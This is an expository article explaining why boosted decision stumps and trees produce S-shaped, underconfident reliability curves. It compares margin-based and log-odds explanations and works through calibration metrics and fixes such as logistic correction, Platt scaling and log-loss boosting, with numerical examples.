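# Why boosted stumps and boosted trees give miscalibrated probabilities, and how the fixes are tested

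## Boosting, reliability diagrams and the error of a probability estimate

Boosting is a machine-learning technique that combines many simple classifiers, usually decision trees, into an accurate one. A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of yes/no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above 30,000, and assigns a prediction to each end point. A boosting algorithm adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree mainly to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote of all the trees. In 1995, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost, the starting point for most of the theory. Its descendants XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are among the most widely used models for tabular data (data in rows and columns).

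A probability is often more useful than a yes-or-no prediction. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give the example of a false alarm that is four times as bad as a missed case. The best policy is then to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This works only if cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be positive 80% of the time.

The vote of a boosted tree ensemble ranks cases well, but when read as a probability it often differs from the observed frequency in a consistent way. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, plotted predicted probability against observed frequency for AdaBoost with trees on eight problems and got an S-shaped curve on every one. There are three competing explanations for the distortion and a few standard corrections. Researchers still disagree about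 whether the corrections reliably reduce the error of the probabilities on ordinary tabular datasets.

### AdaBoost, round by round

Start with m training cases, each with a label y that is +1 for the positive class (say, "will default on the loan") or -1 for the negative class. Every case carries a weight. The weights sum to 1 and begin equal, at 1/m. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, set out what happens in each round:

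1. Fit a base learner, the small model that this round will add, to the weighted cases. Its output for any case is a vote of -1 or +1.
2. Compute its error e, the total weight of the cases it gets wrong.
3. Give it the voting weight alpha = 0.5 ln((1-e)/e).
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified case by exp(alpha) and the weight of each correctly classified case by exp(-alpha), then rescale so that the weights again sum to 1.

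Boosting repeats these steps, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. A base learner no better than a coin toss has a weighted error of e = 0.5 and gets a weight of alpha = 0. One with e = 0.1 gets 1.10, and one with e = 0.01 gets 2.30.

Suppose there are ten cases, each with weight 0.1, and the first base learner misclassifies three of them. Then e = 0.3 and alpha = 0.42. After step 4, each of the three misclassified cases weighs 0.167 and each of the other seven 0.071, so the misclassified cases hold half of the total weight. This happens in every round, whatever the value of e. The base learner just added would therefore have e = 0.5 on the new weights, and the next one has to differ from it. Suppose the second base learner misclassifies three cases that the first got right. Those cases now have low weights, so e is only 0.21 and alpha is 0.65. If the third misclassifies three more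 cases that both of the others got right, it has e = 0.14 and alpha = 0.92. Each model misclassifies three of the ten cases, but the weighted vote gets all ten right, because at most one model is wrong on any case and no single alpha exceeds the sum of the other two.

There are two ways to write down that vote. The boosting score F is the sum of the votes, each multiplied by its alpha:

F(x) = alpha₁h₁(x) + alpha₂h₂(x) + ... + alpha_T h_T(x)

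The normalised vote f is the share of the total alpha that belongs to base learners voting for the positive class, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a case on which the first two base learners vote +1 and the third votes -1, F = 0.42 + 0.65 - 0.92 = 0.15, while f = (0.42 + 0.65)/(0.42 + 0.65 + 0.92) = 0.54. f is F shifted and rescaled so that f is above one half exactly when F is positive, and both therefore give the same classification for every case. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used f as the uncorrected prediction in their experiments. Nothing in the four steps above makes f a probability, although it has the same range as one.

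The theory behind AdaBoost doesn't determine how far F should be from zero either, and a probability depends on that distance. Freund and Schapire proved that the fraction of training cases the vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(e(1-e)). In the ten-case example, this bound is 0.52 after three rounds, when the actual fraction is already zero. If every base learner beats a coin toss by some fixed amount, the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but it only limits how often F has the wrong sign.

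*Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) gives the algorithm with ln((1-e)/e), which omits the factor of 1/2, and raises only the weights of the misclassified cases. After rescaling, the case weights and classifications are the same as in the version with the 1/2. The summed score is twice as large, which matters when it is converted into a probability.

### What stumps and trees can fit

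The smallest useful base learner is a stump, a tree with one split. Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, describes an AT&T telephone help desk that used stumps to work out what callers wanted. Each stump tested whether the caller had said a particular word or short phrase.

A stump splits on one feature, so adding up a thousand stumps gives a score of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + ..., in which each feature's contribution can be a complicated function of that feature but can't depend on the others. Boosted stumps therefore can't learn interactions between features. *Layered Logic Classifiers* (2014) shows this failure with the standard example, the exclusive-or problem. Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two switches is on. If the four combinations are equally common, any stump on either switch is wrong for half the weight, so e = 0.5, alpha = 0 and boosting makes no progress.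 A tree with two levels of splits can classify all four combinations correctly.

Deeper trees can model interactions among more features, and how much this helps depends on the data. On a letter-recognition task, Friedman and colleagues found that AdaBoost with stumps ended at a test error of 18.5%, worse than the 12.4% of one ordinary decision tree. With eight-leaf trees, AdaBoost's error fell to 2.9%. On a simulated problem where the features contributed separately, stumps eventually had a lower error than larger trees.

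Full trees are at the opposite extreme from stumps and are grown without a tight limit on depth. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that boosted full trees are flexible enough to separate all the positive cases from all the negative ones in many training sets. Boosted stumps usually can't do this, and the difference determines which corrections work.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability s, a fraction s of the cases to which it gives that probability are positive. The idea comes from weather forecasting. One forecast of an 80% chance of rain can't be right or wrong by itself, but it should rain on about eighty of a hundred days with that forecast.

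Predictions from a boosted model rarely repeat exactly, so checking calibration requires grouping similar ones. The usual tool is the reliability diagram, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's method for making one is common. It sorts cases not used in training into ten bins by their predictions, from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. It then plots a point for each bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the fraction of positive cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated model gives points near the diagonal.

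Silva Filho and colleagues warn against plotting each point of a reliability diagram at the centre of its bin, which can shift the point sideways by up to half a bin's width and make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Bins of equal width may also hold very unequal numbers of cases, so some people use bins with equal counts. Small bins also give noisy estimates. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which 15 forecasts fell in the 40–49% bin and rain followed 8 of them, or 53%. The standard error on that 53% is about 13 percentage points, so its gap from the forecast range is well within chance. More data reduces the noise, and in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), 500 simulated cases in ten bins were enough to recover roughly the shape of the true curve.

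An S-shaped reliability curve means that a model is underconfident, and an inverted S means that it is overconfident. If 90% of the cases a model scores at 0.7 turn out positive, but only 10% of those it scores at 0.3 do, the first point lies above the diagonal and the second lies below it, so a curve through them forms an S. The predictions should have been further from the middle, at 0.9 and 0.1, so the model separates the classes better than its probabilities suggest. With an inverted S, the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. For example, 70% of the cases scored at 0.9 and 30% of those scored at 0.1 might turn out positive.

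| Predicted probability of the positive class | Observed frequency | Position of the point | Probability given to the likelier class | How often that class occurs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | below the diagonal | 0.7 | 90% | underconfident |
| 0.7 | 90% | above the diagonal | 0.7 | 90% | underconfident |
| 0.1 | 30% | above the diagonal | 0.9 | 70% | overconfident |
| 0.9 | 70% | below the diagonal | 0.9 | 70% | overconfident |

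*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) confirms which distortion produces which shape by altering an existing forecast. Pulling the forecast's values away from the extremes produced an S, and pushing them outwards produced an inverted S. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, also interprets the S as a sign that the classifier could return probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

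The S-shaped curve is sometimes called overconfident, mostly because there is a second kind of reliability diagram. Work on neural networks often plots only the probability of the predicted class against accuracy. On that diagram, a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and a curve above it means underconfidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that this rule doesn't apply to a diagram of the positive class, where underconfidence looks like an S, and advises checking the axis labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states the rule and then describes an S-shaped curve as overconfident at one end and underconfident at the other. That is a mistake for a positive-class diagram, where the S shows underconfidence at both ends. For example, a prediction of 0.3 where the true probability is 0.1 overstates the chance of a positive, but it is underconfident because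 it gives the negative class 0.7 instead of 0.9.

### Scoring probabilities

A reliability diagram shows the shape of an error, but comparing two models, or one model before and after a correction, requires a number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Its square root is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Log-loss, or cross-entropy, is the mean of -ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for all three.

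| Prediction | Outcome | Squared error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.609 |
| **Mean** | | **0.2075** | **0.607** |

The Brier score of these four predictions is 0.2075, the RMSE is √0.2075 = 0.456 and the log-loss is 0.607. The last prediction, the only one on the wrong side of 0.5, accounts for most of both the Brier score and the log-loss. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the Brier score would rise by about 40%, to 0.293, while the log-loss would more than double, to 1.356. If it were exactly 0, its squared error would reach its maximum of 1, but its log-loss would be infinite. For this reason, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had to prevent their models from predicting exactly 0 or 1.

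The Brier score and log-loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, so only the true probability gives the best expected score. If an event has a 90% chance, a prediction of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. Predicting 0.7 instead raises the expected error to 0.13.

With more than two classes the model outputs one probability for each class, and the usual RMSE averages over classes as well as cases. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *Probability Calibration Trees*, write it as

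RMSE = √( (1/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ - yᵢⱼ)² )

where n is now the number of cases and m the number of classes, pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability that case i belongs to class j, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. For two classes this agrees with the simple version, since the two squared errors are equal. Brier's original score sums over the classes without dividing by their number and so runs from 0 to 2, and on that scale the four predictions above would score 0.415. Dividing by m also makes RMSE shrink as classes multiply. A model that spreads its probability evenly has an RMSE of 0.5 with two classes and 0.3 with ten, though it knows nothing in either case. An RMSE averaged over datasets with different numbers of classes mixes these scales.

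### Calibration error and refinement error

A poor Brier score can come from probabilities with the wrong values, or from a model that can't tell the cases apart. Proper scores split exactly into these two parts. Group the cases by prediction, so that group k has n_k cases, a shared prediction p_k and an observed frequency o_k. Then, in the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives for N cases,

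Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k - o_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k o_k(1 - o_k)

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. In a set of twenty cases, suppose ten have a prediction of 0.7, and nine of those are positive; the other ten have a prediction of 0.3, and one of those is positive. Each prediction differs from the fraction of positives in its group by 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. The outcomes in each group are split nine to one, so the refinement error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Brier score is the sum, 0.13.

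Replacing 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.1 removes the calibration error, which lowers the Brier score to 0.09 and RMSE from 0.36 to 0.30. The remaining 0.09 is refinement error, which *Calibeating* (2022) characterises as the lowest Brier score that any relabelling can reach. Log-loss also splits into calibration error and refinement error, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the formulas, which differ from those for the Brier score. With the original predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, log-loss on the twenty cases is 0.441, of which 0.116 is calibration error.

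A calibrator, a function fitted after training to map a model's outputs to better probabilities, is a relabelling of this kind. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) stress in *CalArena* that a calibrator can remove calibration error but can never reduce refinement error, and that it can increase refinement error if it gives the same probability to cases that the model had scored differently. Any drop in the Brier score after recalibration must therefore come from better calibration. The same inference doesn't hold when comparing two different models, because the one with the lower Brier score may separate the classes better.

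The most common measure of calibration error alone is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across the bins of a reliability diagram, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. For the twenty cases, ECE is 0.2 if the two groups are in different bins. If all the cases are in a single bin, the mean prediction and observed frequency are both 0.5, so ECE is zero. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.25, nearly twice that of the miscalibrated model.

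A calibration method can improve calibration while making the predictions worse overall. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that sorts predictions into bins and replaces each with its bin's observed frequency, applied class by class to seven neural networks on a ten-class image dataset. On average, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score to a seventh of its former value, but the Brier score as a whole more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%.

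## First explanation: boosting favours hard cases and draws votes to the middle

An S-shaped curve means predictions are too close to the middle. The oldest explanation for this in boosting starts from AdaBoost's case weights. Each round gives more weight to cases that the vote so far gets wrong or only just gets right, so misclassifying an easy case adds little to a later base learner's weighted error. An easy positive case, whose normalised vote f should be near 1, then receives many negative votes and may end at 0.7 or 0.8.

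### Margins and case weights

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, define the margin of a case as the share of the total alpha that votes for its correct class, minus the largest share that votes for any wrong class. With two classes this is

margin = yF / (alpha₁ + alpha₂ + ... + alpha_T)

The margin is 1 if every base learner classifies the case correctly and -1 if they all get it wrong. The vote as a whole is correct when the margin is positive.

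For a positive case, f = (1 + margin)/2, and for a negative case, f = (1 - margin)/2. A margin of 0.4 therefore means an f of 0.7 for a positive case and 0.3 for a negative one. f is 0 or 1 only when the vote is unanimous, so anything that holds down the margins of easy cases also keeps f away from those values.

The case weights reduce the influence of easy cases. Each round multiplies a case's weight by exp(-alpha) if the vote is correct and by exp(alpha) if it is wrong. Over all rounds, these factors multiply to exp(-yF), apart from the rescaling. A case with yF = 2 therefore has exp(-2) = 0.135 times the weight of a case with yF = 0, and a case with yF = 4 has only 0.018 times that weight.

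In the earlier example with ten cases and three base learners, the total alpha was 2.00. One easy case, which all three base learners classified correctly, has yF = 2.00 and a margin of 1. The three hardest cases, which the third base learner misclassified, have yF = 0.15 and a margin of 0.08. At the start of round four, the easy case has a weight of 0.026 and each of the hardest cases has a weight of 0.167. If the fourth base learner misclassifies the easy case and two of the three cases that the first base learner got wrong, its weighted error is only 0.15, so its alpha is 0.87. The margin of the easy case then drops from 1 to 0.39, while the margins of the three hardest cases rise from 0.08 to 0.36. If these are all positive cases, f falls from 1.00 to 0.70 for the easy case and rises from 0.54 to 0.68 for the hardest ones. The vote still classifies all ten cases correctly, but f is now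 nearly the same for the easy case as for the cases that were hardest a round earlier.

### Giving up margin on easy cases

Schapire and colleagues wanted to explain boosting's accuracy rather than its calibration. They boosted C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, on a letter-recognition dataset. After five rounds the vote classified every training case correctly, yet the test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.1% after 1,000. The margins also changed after round five. The share of training cases with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100. The paper also proves a limit on the error for new cases that depends on how many training cases have a margin below some threshold. Raising a margin from 0.1 to 0.5 can improve that limit, but raising one from 0.9 to 1 makes no difference if the threshold is 0.5.

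Large margins shrank in the same experiments, and after 1,000 rounds of boosting even the largest was well below 1. Schapire and colleagues compared this with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote. Bagging left as many as half of the training cases with a margin of 1, although its test error on the letters was 6.6%, about twice that of boosting. They concluded that AdaBoost raises small margins so aggressively that it significantly reduces large ones.

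Only half of this conclusion is proved. Their theorem about AdaBoost limits the share of training cases with small margins. For instance, if every base learner has a weighted error of at most 0.3, the share with a margin below 0.2 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The evidence that boosting lowers large margins comes from the plots, since the theorem doesn't imply it.

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented bagging, made the stronger claim that AdaBoost is an "equalizer". He calculated the weighted share of base learners that misclassified each training case, and on every dataset he had looked at, this share was nearly the same for all the cases. If the share is 0.2, f is about 0.8 for every positive training case and about 0.2 for every negative one, however obvious or doubtful the case is. If new cases follow the same pattern and the vote is right for about 97% of those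 on each side, then about 97% of the cases at 0.8 are positive, as are about 3% of those at 0.2, and the reliability curve is S-shaped.

Breiman also wrote an algorithm that equalised the shares directly, and its test error was always close to AdaBoost's. He couldn't explain why equal shares should produce a low error. But his shares and Schapire and colleagues' margins describe training cases, while calibration is about new cases.

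### The 2005 histograms and reliability diagrams

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, first published in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana cited Schapire and colleagues' observation and Breiman's equalizer as reasons to expect predictions to move away from 0 and 1. They then supplied the missing evidence by checking this on large test sets.

Their most detailed example is COV_TYPE, a dataset about forest cover. They boosted decision trees on it and plotted a histogram of the predictions and a reliability diagram after 1, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 rounds. With more rounds, the predictions moved from the ends of the scale towards the middle and formed a cluster on each side of the boundary between the classes, which is the pattern an equalizer would produce. The reliability curve also became S-shaped.

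They then ran 1,024 rounds on eight problems, each with 4,000 training cases.

| Problem | Positive class | Share positive | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | Income above $50,000, from census data | 25% | 35,222 |
| COV_TYPE | The most common type of forest cover | 36% | 25,000 |
| LETTER.P1 | The letter O | 3% | 14,000 |
| LETTER.P2 | The letters A to M | 53% | 14,000 |
| HS | One class of soybean field, from aerial images | 24% | 4,366 |
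| SLAC | Particle-physics data | 50% | 25,000 |
| MEDIS | Medical data | 11% | 8,199 |
| MG | Medical data | 17% | 12,807 |

All eight reliability curves were S-shaped, and on seven of the problems no predictions came close to 0 or 1. On the eighth, LETTER.P1, some predictions approached 0, but the number of cases dropped sharply just before 0. One would expect many predictions in that region, because 97% of the cases in LETTER.P1 are negative and most letters look little like an O.

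In a second paper, *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) report a different count, with an S on seven of the same eight problems and ADULT as the exception. For this paper they plotted the best-calibrated model on each problem instead of fixing the number of rounds. Boosting overfitted ADULT so early that its best model had only four rounds, and with more rounds ADULT gave an S as well. The distortion also grew with the number of rounds on COV_TYPE. The margin explanation predicts this, because the weights of easy and hard cases take several rounds to move far apart.

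### Stumps and support vector machines

In the same paper's comparison of ten learning methods, boosted stumps also gave S-shaped curves, and their predictions were the most tightly packed around the middle. This is unsurprising given Schapire and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees margins of only about 0.05 when the base learners' weighted error is 0.45, a realistic figure for stumps late in boosting. Those margins correspond to votes of 0.525 and 0.475. In Schapire and colleagues' experiments, boosted stumps never reached large margins.

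Support vector machines (SVMs) also produced the S-shaped curve. An SVM fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, so it is a "maximum margin" method, like boosting. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana concluded that the S shape is characteristic of all such methods. The curves for neural networks, logistic regression and bagged trees, which are not maximum margin methods, were mostly close to the diagonal.

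The SVM result is weaker evidence than it looks. An SVM's raw output has no fixed range, so Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled it linearly to make the lowest output 0 and the highest 1. A few extreme outputs are then enough to squeeze the others together. If the outputs run from -5 to 5 but most lie between -1.5 and 1.5, most of the rescaled predictions fall between 0.35 and 0.65, regardless of how the SVM treats margins. The two researchers called this a poor way to scale SVM predictions and used it only as a baseline. SVMs and AdaBoost are also only loosely similar. Schapire and colleagues point out that an SVM maximises the smallest margin, whereas AdaBoost minimises a sum of exponentials over all the cases, and that the two methods measure margins on different scales.

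### Random forests and the noise of averaging

Random forests show that a mildly S-shaped curve can arise without any emphasis on hard cases. A random forest is a form of bagging that also restricts each split to a random subset of the features. It averages the predictions of its trees and does not give extra weight to cases that earlier trees got wrong. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana still found S-shaped curves for forests on five of their eight problems, most clearly on the two letter problems, though the shape was less pronounced than for boosting.

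They attribute this to variance, meaning the differences between trees that come from the randomness in their training. No tree can predict less than 0, so when a case has no chance of being positive, any error raises the average. If 90 trees out of 100 predict 0 and 10 predict 0.3, the forest predicts 0.03. Near 1, errors lower the average for the same reason. For a case with a true probability of 0.5, errors in the two directions can cancel out. The effect is stronger in random forests than in ordinary bagged trees because the restriction on features makes their trees differ more.

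Later work on forests supports this account. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) varied the number of features considered at each split. When there are more features to choose from, the trees are more alike and the forest's predictions move closer to 0 and 1. The distortion need not be large. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, tested a wide range of calibration methods on synthetic and real data and found that a well-tuned forest does as well as or better than the leading methods.

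The same one-sided limit applies to boosted votes, since f must stay between 0 and 1. A boosted ensemble of 1,024 trees gives an obvious negative case an f of 0 only if all 1,024 vote against it. AdaBoost makes such agreement especially unlikely, because its reweighting forces each base learner to differ from the one before. In both the variance explanation and the margin explanation, therefore, votes fall near the middle because trees disagree. The disagreement comes from random training in a forest and from the focus on hard cases in boosting.

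### Do margins cause the S?

In *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning*, Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020) use margins to argue for the opposite distortion. They argue that boosting pushes margins up towards 1, so f must go to 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. They trained ensembles of ten naive Bayes classifiers (simple models that treat features as independent within each class) with a version of AdaBoost for data that arrives in small batches. On the two datasets they plotted, the values of f piled up near 0 and 1.

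Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Raising the margin of a hard case that the vote already gets right moves its f outwards, and lowering the margin of an easy case moves its f inwards. Which effect dominates depends on the base learners and the number of rounds. The ten naive Bayes classifiers must have agreed about most cases, since f piled up at the ends, while a thousand trees or stumps evidently didn't. Knowing that boosting favours large margins is therefore not enough to predict an S.

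The 2005 plots don't establish the cause either. They show that central votes and S-shaped curves occur together, but when a model separates the classes well, anything that squeezes its predictions towards the middle produces an S. Calculating f also squeezes the predictions in every one of these plots, because it divides F by the total alpha, which grows with each round. More rounds therefore bring both more attention to hard cases and a larger divisor, so the sequence on COV_TYPE can't separate their effects.

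Bagged trees come closest to a control. They also combine many trees into a number between 0 and 1, but they don't reweight cases, and they are well calibrated on most of the eight problems. This supports the margin explanation, since averaging trees evidently doesn't produce a strong S shape in general. But bagging averages trees that each estimate the probability directly, whereas AdaBoost adds up votes to minimise a different quantity, so the methods differ in more than their case weights. A cleaner test would keep one boosted ensemble's case weights and votes fixed and change only the formula that turns F into a probability.

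## Second explanation: the vote is a log-odds score read as a probability

The second explanation is that the normalised vote f is the wrong way to turn the boosting score F into a probability. Friedman and colleagues showed in 2000 that F estimates half the log-odds of the positive class, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1-p)). If so, F can be an accurate estimate of half the log-odds for a case even when f is far from the true probability.

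A single stump might split the cases so that 90% are positive on one side and 10% on the other. It misclassifies a tenth of the cases, so e = 0.1 and alpha = 0.5 ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10. A case on the positive side has F = 1.10, which is half the log-odds of 0.9. But f is 1, because the only vote is for the positive class.

Now suppose boosting adds twenty more base learners, each with an alpha of 0.1, and ten of them vote each way on this case. Their votes cancel, so F is still 1.10 and the case is as likely to be positive as it was before. But the total alpha has grown to 3.10, which lowers f to 0.68.

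### Why F is half the log-odds

AdaBoost's steps reduce the exponential loss, exp(-yF), although the algorithm is stated without a loss function. This loss is small when F is large and has the right sign, and it grows quickly when F has the wrong sign. Buja, Mease and Wyner (2007), in *Comment*, credit Breiman with first interpreting AdaBoost as a way to minimise this loss. His calculations used only training cases, so they didn't show what F estimates. Friedman and colleagues worked with the whole population from which the cases come.

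Consider all the cases with the same features, and let p be the fraction of them that are positive.

1. A positive case has a loss of exp(-F) and a negative case has a loss of exp(F), so the expected loss is p exp(-F) + (1-p) exp(F).
2. The derivative with respect to F is -p exp(-F) + (1-p) exp(F).
3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so p exp(-F) = (1-p) exp(F).
4. Multiplying both sides by exp(F) and dividing by 1-p gives exp(2F) = p/(1-p).
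5. Taking logarithms gives F = 0.5 ln(p/(1-p)), which is half the log-odds.
6. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1+exp(-2F)).

For p = 0.9, the expected loss is 1 at F = 0, falls to 0.6 at F = 1.10 and rises to 0.86 at F = 2. Beyond 1.10, the loss from the few negative cases grows faster than the loss from the positive cases shrinks.

Step 3 can also be explained with case weights, because AdaBoost weights each case by exp(-yF), apart from rescaling. Among ten cases with the same features, nine of them positive, F = 1.10 gives each positive case a weight of 1/3 and the negative case a weight of 3. Both classes then have a total weight of 3, so moving F in either direction would not lower the exponential loss. According to the margin explanation, the extra weight on misclassified cases causes the distortion, but here it stops F at the right value.

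AdaBoost's formula for alpha comes from the same minimisation. Adding a base learner with weighted error e and voting weight alpha multiplies the average loss on the training cases by (1-e) exp(-alpha) + e exp(alpha). This factor is smallest when alpha = 0.5 ln((1-e)/e). Each round therefore gives the new base learner the weight that minimises this loss, but leaves the earlier weights unchanged.

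If boosting minimised the squared error (y-F)² instead of the exponential loss, the best F would be the average of y, which is 2p-1, and (1+F)/2 would be the probability. The normalised vote is (1+F/S)/2, where S is the total alpha, so using it as a probability treats F/S as if it had been fitted by squared error. Friedman and colleagues found that squared error works quite well for classification, but not as well as the exponential loss or log-loss. They attributed this to squared error penalising scores that are "too correct". For a positive case, for example, F = 3 has the same squared error as F = -1.

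The derivation assumes unlimited data and that F can take any value for each combination of features, but AdaBoost builds F greedily out of stumps or trees, from a finite sample. The result still holds for a group of training cases that share a single value of F, such as the cases in one leaf (end point) of a tree. The best F for the group is half the log-odds of the group's proportion of positive cases. If every case in the group is positive, the best F is infinite, which is the starting point of the third explanation.

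### From log-odds to an S-shaped curve

F and f are easy to convert into each other. Since f is the positive share of the total alpha,

F = Sf - S(1-f) = S(2f-1)

Putting this into step 6 gives

p = 1/(1+exp(-2S(2f-1)))

If F is half the log-odds, this is the reliability curve of f. It is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. It crosses the diagonal at f = 0.5, where its slope is S.

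| Normalised vote f | p if S = 1 | p if S = 2 | p if S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |

With S = 2, 83% of the cases at f = 0.7 are positive and, by symmetry, 17% of the cases at f = 0.3 are positive. The curve is therefore S-shaped, and f is underconfident.

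With S = 1, f = 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 0.83, so f is overconfident. The curve becomes S-shaped only when S is greater than 1. Even then it crosses back over the diagonal near the ends, since a unanimous vote with S = 2 corresponds to 0.98, not 1.

Every round adds to S, so the curve should steepen as boosting continues. This agrees with the COV_TYPE plots, in which the S shape emerged as the number of rounds rose. The formula also explains where the votes fall. It can be rearranged as f = 0.5 + F/(2S), so a case with p = 0.9 should have an f of 0.77 when S = 2, 0.61 when S = 5 and 0.51 when S = 100. A thousand stumps with a weighted error of 0.45 each have a total alpha of about 100, so their votes should cluster around 0.5 even for cases that are nearly certain.

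These figures are calculated, not measured, but they make this explanation easier to test than the margin explanation, which predicts central votes but not how steep the curve will be. In this explanation, the steepness follows from S, which is known once training ends. If the observed slope at 0.5 is lower than S, then F exaggerates the log-odds. The COV_TYPE plots can't show whether it does, because they show f but not S.

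The two explanations overlap. A case's margin is yF/S, so an easy case's margin shrinks whenever S grows faster than F, as it does when base learners disagree. In the margin explanation, a vote near the middle means that boosting has made the model less certain about the easy cases. But if the log-odds explanation is right, F may still give the right probability when read as log-odds, and dividing by S obscures it.

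### Logistic correction

The obvious remedy is to skip f and apply step 6 to F, which gives p = 1/(1+exp(-2F)). This method, called logistic correction, has no parameters to fit, so it needs no calibration set.

In the earlier example with ten cases, the fourth base learner lowered f from 1.00 to 0.70 for an easy positive case and raised it from 0.54 to 0.68 for the hardest ones. With logistic correction, the probability goes from 0.98 to 0.90 for the easy case and from 0.57 to 0.89 for the hardest. The correction therefore moves both kinds of case away from 0.5 but leaves them almost equal. Within one ensemble, the correction is an increasing function of f, so it can't restore a distinction that is no longer present in the votes. If Breiman's equalizer makes easy and doubtful new cases look alike, the result is refinement error.

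Whether the exponent needs the factor of 2 depends on the version of AdaBoost. In the version without the 1/2 in alpha, the score is already the full log-odds, so the right formula is 1/(1+exp(-F)). With the wrong formula, a case that should get 0.90 gets 0.99 if the exponent has an extra factor of 2, or 0.75 if the factor is missing.

Written in terms of f, logistic correction is

p = 1/(1+exp(-4Sf + 2S))

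Platt scaling, one of the standard calibrators, uses the same family of curves. Its formula, in scikit-learn's calibration guide, is 1/(1+exp(Af+B)), with A and B chosen to fit labelled cases. Logistic correction is the special case in which A = -4S and B = 2S, so when S = 2, A is -8 and B is 4. If F were consistently twice as large as it should be, fitting A and B to the data could correct this by giving -4 and 2 instead. Platt scaling can also move the point at which p = 0.5 away from f = 0.5, where it is fixed in logistic correction.

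Good results from Platt scaling are therefore weak evidence for the log-odds explanation, since a fitted sigmoid can straighten many S-shaped curves whatever their cause. Good results from logistic correction are stronger evidence, because its coefficients come from theory alone. Logistic correction also comes close to the cleaner test of the margin explanation, because it changes only the formula that turns the vote into a probability. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it worked about as well as fitted calibrators on boosted stumps but did badly on boosted full trees.

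Buja and colleagues accept the derivation but argue that boosting yields probabilities "in theory but not in practice" unless one regularises it by limiting how closely it fits the training data. They add that regularising makes the classifications worse.

### Boosting with log-loss

Another option is to train the ensemble on log-loss from the start. If the predicted probability is 1/(1+exp(-2F)), the log-loss for a case is ln(1+exp(-2yF)). Because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, the best F is again half the log-odds.

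Near F = 0, the exponential loss and log-loss have almost the same shape, but the exponential loss penalizes bad mistakes much more heavily. At yF = -3, the exponential loss is 20.1 and log-loss is 6.0. For a positive case with predicted probability p, the exponential loss is √((1-p)/p), the form used in scikit-learn's source file *loss.py*. If p is 0.001, the exponential loss is 31.6 and log-loss is 6.9.

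Like log loss, the exponential loss is a proper scoring rule, so AdaBoost's choice of loss doesn't by itself make its probabilities wrong. In 2007, Buja and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to recommend one loss over the other, and they rejected the claim that boosting with log loss had been shown to estimate probabilities better.

Collins, Schapire and Singer showed in 2002 that a small change to AdaBoost's case weights makes it minimise log-loss. Each case's weight becomes the probability that the current model gives to the wrong class, instead of exp(-yF). This weight can't exceed 1, so a badly misclassified case can't dominate the training. A case with yF = -3 has twenty times the weight of a case with yF = 0 in AdaBoost, but only twice the weight with log-loss.

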